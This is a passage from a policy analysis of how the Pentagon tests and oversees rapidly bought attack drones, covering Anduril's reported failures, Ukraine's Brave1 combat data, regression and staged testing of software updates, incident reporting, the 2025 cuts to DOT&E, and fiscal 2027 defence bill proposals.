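Chomsky reports the company's reply in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. "We do fail … a lot," Anduril said, adding that it runs thousands of tests a year and that critics had picked out a few failures without their context. It said it had found and fixed the Ghost fault, after which soldiers flew the drone successfully in the same exercise. It also fixed the boats' software before testing resumed. Its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told Semafor that an industry facing disruption would naturally look for ways to knock the company down.

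Anduril is right that a firm which tests hard will have crashes, but its figures don't show how reliable the product is. It says that 13 Army units flew Ghost X for more than 1,200 hours in a year, and that one brigade's flights averaged about half an hour. At that length, 1,200 hours would be about 2,400 flights. The hours don't show whether there was one crash in those flights, which would be an excellent record for a small drone, or 100, which would be worrying. A buyer should ask how many flights and failures each version has had.

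### The case for fielding early

Supporters of early fielding have a strong argument, because troops can also lose lives and opportunities while they wait. Suppose a drone available today hits its target in 60% of attacks, and a version that hits in 85% will take three more months. If troops make 1,000 attacks a month, they give up 1,800 hits by waiting. The better drone then adds 250 hits a month compared with the current one, so it would need more than seven months to make up the loss. By then the enemy would probably have changed its jamming several times.

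This is the reasoning behind the Drone Dominance official's remark, reported by Inside Unmanned Systems, that the programme was "happy to get the 60 percent solution" and work out the rest later. Anduril makes the same case for an "85 percent solution".

Troops also discover faults in combat that testers miss, as Ukrainian soldiers did with Anduril's Altius and Ghost drones. Anduril says both struggled against Russian jamming early in the war, when many drones hit their targets only 10 to 15% of the time. Its engineers worked alongside Ukrainian units and redesigned Ghost as Ghost X. But sources told Reuters that Anduril had misunderstood how terrain and jamming would affect its drones, and problems continued after Ghost X arrived in December 2023, according to DroneXL (2025). Anduril says the new model met its performance standards in Ukraine and in US government jamming tests.

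*Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that GAO also recommends repeated user feedback, but as part of good testing.

The argument for early fielding holds when the unfinished 40% affects range, accuracy or battery life, which troops can plan around, but not when it affects the fuze or the abort command.

### What Brave1 can and cannot show

Ukraine has the most developed system for learning how drones perform in combat. Its government launched Brave1 in April 2023 to connect defence firms with funding, testing and military units. Through the Brave1 online market, units can order equipment with points they earn for strikes confirmed on video. Firms therefore learn quickly which products units choose for combat, and a drone that stops working against new jamming should soon lose customers.

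The videos are much better evidence of successes than of failure rates. Suppose units launch 1,500 of drone A and 500 of drone B, then upload videos confirming 300 strikes by A and 200 by B. Drone B hit its target 40% of the time and A only 20%, even though A has more confirmed strikes. To calculate these rates, an analyst needs a record of every launch, including those of drones that vanished.

Even complete launch records would leave some questions unanswered. A drone may get better results because skilled units prefer it. When a drone disappears behind enemy lines, nobody can examine the wreck to learn whether a jammer, a flat battery or a software error brought it down. A points system based on enemy losses also gives units no reward for reporting that a drone nearly attacked their own side.

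Combat results also apply best to similar fighting. A drone that succeeds over Ukrainian fields may lack the range for the Pacific or fail in tropical rain. A Pentagon buyer should treat strong results from Ukraine as good evidence that a drone is useful in that war, and test separately for safety and for other climates.

### Updates that outrun their tests

The faster a firm responds to feedback, the sooner its test results go out of date. The Drone Dominance official said the battlefield changes about every 45 days. If a firm updated its drone that often and a full retest took 30 days, the results for each version would arrive only about 15 days before the next update.

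If troops receive each version immediately, they have no test results for two-thirds of the time they use it. If they wait for the results, they use only tested versions, but each one is 30 days old when it arrives and 75 days old when the next replaces it. For the last 30 of the 45 days they use it, the version is more than 45 days old and the threat has probably changed.

Full retests would also overwhelm the ranges. Eight updates a year would require about 240 days of testing for a single product, so ten winning designs would need between six and seven ranges working all year.

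| Method | What it does well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full retest | Finds new faults and old ones across all the original conditions | Results arrive late, at high cost |
| Regression tests on a fixed set | Shows within days whether an update has damaged something that worked | Misses faults outside the set |
| Staged release | Limits how many troops meet a new fault at once | The first unit takes the risk, and rare faults stay hidden |
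| Expiry date on approval | Forces officials to look again when evidence is old | Finds no faults by itself |

In a regression test, testers repeat the same trials on the old and new versions. They should compare individual cases as well as totals. If the old software recognises 180 of 200 vehicles and the new software 188, the update may have gained 14 vehicles in clear weather and lost six in snow. A commander in snowy mountains would then be better off with the old version. As in a contest, testers must keep the test images secret and replace some of them regularly.

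The Pentagon could stage the release of an update by giving it to one unit for 50 flights before sending it to everyone else. If a new fault appears in 5% of flights, the unit has a 92% chance of seeing it at least once. If the fault appears once in 1,000 flights, the chance is only 5%. Staged release is therefore likely to catch a common radio problem but will probably miss a rare attack on the wrong vehicle. It also requires a way to reinstall the old version, which firms should demonstrate before the first delivery.

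An expiry date guards against an approval that stays valid after the product or the threat has changed. The Army's open-ended safety releases are valid only while the hardware and software stay the same, so a drone updated every 45 days would lose its release at the first update. Officials therefore need to decide in advance which changes are small enough not to invalidate a release. If an approval is due to expire during an operation, a senior commander should be able to extend it briefly, in writing, but not repeatedly.

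The best arrangement would combine these methods according to what the update changes. A change to the arming system should always go through a new safety review before any soldier handles it. A new target-recognition model could have three days of regression tests, then a week of flights with decoys, lost links and surprise aborts. One unit could use it from day 10 and everyone else from day 17, which leaves 28 days of general use before the next version. A new menu on the operator's screen could skip the decoy flights but should still go to one unit first.

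Small changes can add up even if each passes its regression tests. Testers should run the full 30-day retest on every fourth version, and the approval should expire if they don't. That would take about 60 days of range time a year for each product, instead of the 240 needed to fully retest every version.

### Reporting incidents and withdrawing a product

Staged release works only if the first unit reports what goes wrong and somebody can act on the report. The 2025 accidents show how incomplete this information can be. The July collision became public because Reuters obtained the videos. After the June accident, Navy officials did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent the command. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561* records the June accident, but its wording follows press accounts. The OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail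 in Tests and Combat* (2025) is a similar public entry about Anduril.

Other customers need this information too. Taiwan's army told Reuters that it had received 131 Anduril drones in 2025. If an American unit finds a dangerous fault in the same model, Taiwanese troops should be told directly. Manson writes that after the June accident, rival boat companies agreed to start sharing safety lessons, which is a useful precedent.

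A scheme that fields drones early should set these rules before the first delivery:

- *What units report.* Injuries, unintended arming, attacks on the wrong object, failed aborts and loss of control, including cases in which nobody was hurt.
- *What they attach.* The drone's serial number, its hardware and software versions, the flight log and any video.
- *How soon.* Within a day for a dangerous fault, with no penalty for the unit or for a firm that reports its own mistake promptly.
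- *Who receives it.* The safety board, the test agency and every service or ally that uses the same part or software.
- *Who can ground the product.* A named safety official outside the purchasing office, who can stop the use of one version or the whole design.

The official should be able to ground an updated system without waiting for statistical proof that the update made it less safe. Suppose the old version caused one accident in 2,000 flights and the new version causes three in the same number. Even if the underlying accident rate were still one in 2,000, three or more accidents would happen about 8% of the time, so the update may not be to blame. But grounding the new version for a few days while engineers read the logs does far less harm than a fourth accident would, especially if troops can go back to the old version.

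The contract has to make withdrawal practical. Pausing payments, as DIU reportedly did with L3Harris, puts pressure on a supplier but does not disable anything troops already hold. The buyer also needs a list of where each version is, a secure way to restore earlier software, and a right to have the firm repair or replace dangerous products at the firm's expense. In combat, a senior commander may still decide that using a grounded drone is safer than having none. That commander should know the fault, accept the risk in writing and warn the soldiers who will launch the drone.

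## Independent oversight of testing and the reforms proposed to it

A safety official can ground a drone that troops already have. Before a weapon reaches troops, the main independent evaluator of whether it works is the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), but it does not review most purchases made through challenges. DOT&E has also lost most of its civilian posts since May 2025, so it has less capacity to review purchases when the law doesn't require it to.

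### What DOT&E can and cannot do

Congress created the office after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed tests. The Senate approved it by 91 votes to 5, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026). The director reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, not to the officials who buy weapons.

For each programme on its list, DOT&E makes sure that the test plan calls for adequate operational and live-fire trials. It then confirms that the trials took place and evaluates the results, as explained in POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*. (POGO, the Project on Government Oversight, is a watchdog group that opposes the cuts.)

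DOT&E can delay a trial by refusing to approve the plan, but it cannot veto the weapon. A major programme must wait for DOT&E's report before full-rate production, though officials may still go ahead if the report is unfavourable. Its influence therefore depends on people outside the purchasing office reading its reports, especially members of Congress deciding what to fund.

### Why contests rarely reach the oversight list

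The law puts programmes on DOT&E's oversight list mainly because of their cost and lets the office choose the rest. The law does not name the middle-tier pathway, which suits many contest winners. Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more middle-tier purchases, but in February 2026 only 15 of roughly 110 were on the list. A prototype that no armed service has yet placed on a pathway is even easier to miss.

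Cost is a poor guide to danger, although there is good reason to start with it, since no small office could review every drone order. First place in the second Drone Dominance contest earned an order for 8,000 drones, most of them armed, for about $52 million. That is much less than the cost of a fleet of tanker aircraft, but a fault in the drones' shared software could injure far more of the soldiers who use them.

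### The May 2025 order

On 27 May 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff and drop work the law did not require. An internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, he wrote in the memorandum quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). He expected the changes to save $300 million a year.

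Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*, reports another possible motive. Her sources said the decision was at least partly a response to DOT&E's plans to oversee testing of Golden Dome, the administration's missile defence project. The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't easily check this.

Before the order, DOT&E had 126 authorised civilian posts, of which 106 were filled. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* reports that the order left 30 civilian posts, 15 military staff and one senior leader. By January 2026 the number of civilian posts had recovered to 45, but unevenly. GAO's breakdown shows that the cyber team had 9 of its original 10 posts, while the air and land teams, which seem the most likely to deal with small attack drones, had 11 of their original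 33.

The order also ended all contractor support within seven days. The most important contractor was the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit whose statisticians have advised the Pentagon on how many trials a test needs. It also manages the Pentagon's raw test data. DOT&E's action officers, who each follow particular programmes, had trouble accessing the data for about two months.

DOT&E's deputy directors had been senior executives, roughly equal in standing to a two-star general. The reorganisation abolished their positions and added their duties to those of lower-ranking action officers. Rank matters in a dispute over a test plan because someone from DOT&E may have to tell a general that the plan is not good enough.

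### GAO's review of the cuts

Congress asked GAO to examine the reorganisation. Between January and June 2026, its auditors compared staffing data from before and after the order, read documents from DOT&E and the Institute for Defense Analyses, and interviewed Pentagon officials.

The oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after four years at 237 or more. The staff cuts do not explain the whole drop. Military Times (2026) notes that some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, while DOT&E decided that others no longer needed oversight.

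The remaining staff still have more work, with nearly four programmes for each authorised civilian post at the January 2026 level, up from about two before the cuts. Action officers told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. One of the gaps in expertise was in electronic warfare, which matters because drone makers are competing to resist jamming. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some of the office's processes.

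The finding most relevant to challenges is that action officers feared the armed services could use the middle-tier pathway and other rapid prototyping to avoid operational and live-fire tests. This is not an established fact. The officers had just watched their office shrink, and the published accounts of the review do not identify a service that chose the pathway for this reason. The pathway also requires its own operational demonstration, so a service that uses it is more likely to avoid independent oversight than to avoid testing altogether.

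GAO made no formal recommendations but raised several questions for Congress, including whether the law should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee middle-tier programmes in some form, and whether the director has enough authority over staffing to do what Congress expects. Congress had told DOT&E to report on the effects of the reorganisation within 60 days of the 2026 spending law, but the office had not done so by May.

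### The removal of public reports

On 30 July 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, according to POGO. The link to its current oversight list now works only for people with a Common Access Card, which the Pentagon issues to its staff and some contractors.

A Pentagon official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to turn the weapons testing reports into detailed profiles of American military weaknesses, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The concern is reasonable in principle. The reports are unclassified, but OECD's *Pentagon Removes Public Access to Weapons Testing Reports Over AI-Driven Security Risks* (2026) explains that the Pentagon fears what somebody could learn by combining them. AI makes it easy to collect details scattered across 25 volumes.

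Removing the old reports offers little protection, though, because any foreign intelligence service could have downloaded them years ago. POGO found many of the files still on the Pentagon's website on 17 August, at their old addresses, and has published an archive. Withholding future reports would protect more information, but it would also stop the public from learning about new faults. It may also be illegal, because one law requires DOT&E to give Congress an unclassified version of its annual report with no restrictions on sharing, and another requires the Pentagon to post such reports online.

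Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats on the armed services committees, wrote to Hegseth on 12 August. They asked him to restore the reports, reverse the cuts and answer 26 questions within two weeks, including whether defence companies helped decide which programmes left the oversight list. Defense News mentioned no reply in its article of 31 August. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, which campaigns against wasteful spending, told Military Times it was "suspicious" that officials had gutted the office before proposing a huge increase in the defence budget.

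Challenge programmes lose little directly, since few of their products reach DOT&E. But without the card, a small firm or outside reviewer can no longer easily check whether a product is on the current list. The organisers of Drone Dominance also keep their scoring method secret, so outsiders have little independent evidence about the drones the contests select.

### The case for less central oversight

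Hegseth mainly argues that slow delivery endangers troops too. In November 2025 he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The House Armed Services Committee has also called the acquisition system "too slow, rigid and bureaucratic", according to AFCEA's *FY26 NDAA Text Outlines Acquisition Reform*.

Reformers also object to duplication. Each armed service already has an agency that plans operational tests and reports on them, and DOT&E then reviews the same plan and writes its own assessment. If the service's testers are competent, the money for the second review might be better spent on range time. The $300 million that Hegseth expects to save each year equals the minimum budget of the second Drone Dominance round.

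Testing is also more useful when it happens early and involves the product's users. GAO, which supports oversight, recommends this too. The Drone Dominance contests already collect soldiers' opinions early, while firms can still correct confusing controls at low cost. A report to Congress just before full-rate production comes too late for such low-cost corrections.

### The case for an independent judge

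Critics answer that a service's test agency belongs to the service that wants the weapon. Army testers, however honest and skilled, may work for generals who have promised Congress a weapon, while DOT&E's staff have no such promise to defend. In 1986 Congress made DOT&E responsible for live-fire testing after Army officials had allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armoured vehicle.

According to the letter from Senator Warren's office, the services are cutting their own testers at the same time. If so, the complaint about duplication is also weaker, because a second review is more useful when the first team is overstretched. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the cuts "reckless and damaging" and warned that a skeleton crew could not properly oversee critical programmes.

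Murphy argues that the cuts will cost more than they save. That is plausible for any weapon the Pentagon buys in bulk, because a fault that takes a few days of engineering to fix before production may require a recall afterwards. But he gives no estimate, and the Pentagon has not published the analysis behind its own $300 million figure.

### Does oversight cause delay or prevent failures?

The evidence does not suggest that DOT&E is the main cause of delay. In 2019, GAO put the average time for major programmes to deliver a first capability at about 10 years. The Pentagon rewrote its acquisition policies in 2020 to emphasise speed, but by June 2025 the average had risen to about 12 years. The comparison is rough because the two groups of programmes differ, but lighter procedures did not produce a general improvement. GAO attributes more of the delay to unrealistic plans and, in its July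 2026 assessment, to immature technology.

DOT&E usually takes 30 days to review a final test plan. That would seriously delay a short contest, but it is less than 1% of a 12-year programme. The reformers' complaint is therefore stronger for contests, which DOT&E rarely oversees, than for the big programmes it does oversee. The trials that DOT&E insists on can take much longer than the review, but nobody appears to have measured how much delay they cause.

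The evidence that oversight prevents failures is also limited. The M16 and the Bradley show what can happen when no independent body checks a weapon, but a few old scandals cannot show how many failures DOT&E has prevented since. GAO concluded that the cuts raise the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults, but it did not confirm any such case. The lack of a confirmed case is only slightly reassuring, because the cuts are recent and fewer people are now looking for faults.

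The Pentagon could learn more by comparing the programmes that left the oversight list with those that stayed. Researchers would record when each programme delivered and how many serious faults its users reported in the first two years, and would have to exclude programmes that left because they had been cancelled or had finished testing. Until then, it seems wiser to make outside review faster than to remove it, because a programme can recover from a month's delay more easily than troops can recover from a dangerous fault in thousands of weapons.

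### Reforms already in force

In November 2025, Hegseth ordered officials to reduce test oversight and modernise test infrastructure. He also replaced the executives who had supervised groups of programmes with "portfolio acquisition executives", under a system that puts speed first. The reduction in oversight changes little for contests, since most were already outside DOT&E's oversight. Better infrastructure could affect them much more, for example by giving organisers modern jammers.

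Congress took the opposite approach a month later, when the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. Section 904 requires the Secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to carry out its duties, including contracts with research centres like the Institute for Defense Analyses. Warren and Norcross think that GAO's audit shows the Pentagon is not complying. Even full compliance would do little for contests unless DOT&E chose to oversee them. The act strengthened outside testing for large programmes, but it loosened the requirements for some smaller purchases by making it easier to order commercial products in quantity after a technical review.

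The Test Resource Management Center's role in running contests is the reform that has changed them most. Before Drone Dominance, DIU could have organised a contest without test-range specialists. The center knows how to instrument a range and collect comparable data, and it can apply lessons from one Gauntlet to the next. But it shares responsibility for the programme's success with DIU, so it is not a fully independent judge. The organisers could cheaply make the judging more independent by having the center collect the data and a service's operational test agency score them.

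Some smaller initiatives would each improve one kind of test without adding independent oversight. They include the government-paid safety reviews for drone warheads, the MYSTIC DEPOT call for common AI testing software and the researchers' proposal for an AI branch of the software pathway.

### Reforms that stalled or went into reverse

GAO's December 2025 report made 13 recommendations to the Secretary of Defense and the heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. By 12 August 2026 it had addressed none of them, according to Warren and Norcross.

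GAO had compared the Pentagon's testing policies with the methods of leading companies and checked the documents of eight weapons programmes. Its recommendations cover three main changes, which would affect a challenge differently:

- *Testers help write the acquisition strategy.* This would help most. A tester who joined before DIU signed a prototype agreement could ask for spare drones, training data and measurable success criteria.
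- *Testing happens in repeated cycles, with digital twins.* A digital twin is a computer model of a product that engineers keep up to date with data from the real one. Contests already repeat their trials, but a small firm with a $4,500 drone may not have such a model.
- *Users give their opinions throughout.* The Gauntlets already do this well during the contest. The change would add more if it also covered the months after delivery.

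Even revised policies might not apply to a prototype that has no pathway. An organiser can adopt the first change now by inviting a service's test agency to comment on the draft agreement.

Two older reforms have been set back. Congress funded more oversight of middle-tier purchases in 2024, but staff cuts at DOT&E in 2025 undermined it. DOT&E has since regained 15 of the 96 posts it lost. Public access to its reports ended in July 2026.

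### What Congress is considering for fiscal 2027

The next defence authorization act had not become law by early December 2026. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, but the Senate voted against taking up its committee's bill, according to POGO (2026). Negotiators from the two chambers could still combine the texts. The table covers the provisions most relevant to testing, based on the versions that the two armed services committees approved in June and the summaries of those versions.

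| Proposal | Chamber | Would it change testing in a challenge? |
|---|---|---|
| Senior executives as DOT&E's deputy directors | House | Only if DOT&E oversees the purchase |
| A directory of test sites, and regional test hubs | House | Yes, by making varied terrain and weather easier to find |
| Test corridors for small drones | House | Yes, especially for jamming |
| DIU prizes worth up to $15 million | House | It would allow more contests but sets no minimum test |
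| Reporting of AI incidents | Both | Yes, if organisers use the reports to design new trials |
| New testing rules for autonomous weapons | Both | Yes, for drones that select their own targets |
| Changes to an "alternative test and evaluation pathway" | Senate | It depends on which programmes officials designate |

The House's directory and corridors would address practical problems that contests have already met. The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would give the Test Resource Management Center 180 days to list every suitable test site in the country, including those of universities, companies and the National Guard. The organisers of DIU's Project G.I., whose Arctic drones had to work at −40°C, could have used such a list to find a colder site than the Californian coast. The directory would list only places to test, so it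 would not replace the shared store of test results that GAO asked Congress to consider. DOT&E would still rely on a contractor to manage its data.

For the drone corridors, officials would have to identify the equipment needed to simulate the loss of communications and satellite navigation. They would also have to identify the laws and policies that obstruct jamming tests and recommend solutions. This would make someone responsible for dealing with those obstacles, but it would not give firms permission to use GPS jammers.

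The prize pilot is less reassuring. DIU could award cash or contracts, and the award would count as a competitive purchase. Prizes above $2 million would need the under secretary's approval unless a portfolio acquisition executive elsewhere in the Pentagon paid at least half of the amount above $2 million, which would be at least $4 million for a $10 million prize. An executive paying that much has good reason to ask for evidence that the product works, but may still care more about its range than about whether it fails safely. The same bill requires the organisers of a separate biotechnology contest to set procedures for "testing, judging, and verification". Congress should put the same words in the DIU pilot, because the winning product may be a weapon.

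Committees in both chambers want more information about AI failures. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* describes a programme to report, track and correct AI incidents and vulnerabilities from development to operations. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposes a central repository of incidents as part of its law on autonomous weapons. Either could help contest organisers a great deal. For example, if a unit reported that a drone had locked on to an ambulance, the organisers could put an ambulance on the range in the next Gauntlet, six months later.

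The House would also make the Pentagon update its policies on autonomous weapons and on AI that influences decisions to use force. The new policies would have to require testing and rapid revalidation, which means checking a system again after it changes. They could cover AI agents that advise commanders, which the current directive on autonomous weapons leaves out. Rapid revalidation would also suit drones that receive new software every few weeks, provided officials define which updates need another test.

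The U.S. Senate's *An original bill to authorize appropriations for fiscal year 2027* (2026) would revise the existing requirement for an alternative test pathway and add a section on developing and testing low-cost weapons. These changes could help contests if they led to short tests designed for cheap products. They could also give officials another way to avoid harder tests, so who judges the tests would matter as much as how long they last.

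None of the proposals in the table would require DOT&E to oversee middle-tier purchases. Congress could cover many of the riskiest ones with modest added work by having DOT&E approve the test plan for any contest that will lead to an order of, say, 1,000 or more armed drones. A single plan could have covered all 23 designs in Gauntlet II, so the office would not need to study each firm's drone. To protect the schedule, the contest could proceed if DOT&E did not object within ten working days. A reviewer with that power could have asked before the first flight why the published rules contained no test for attacks on the wrong target.
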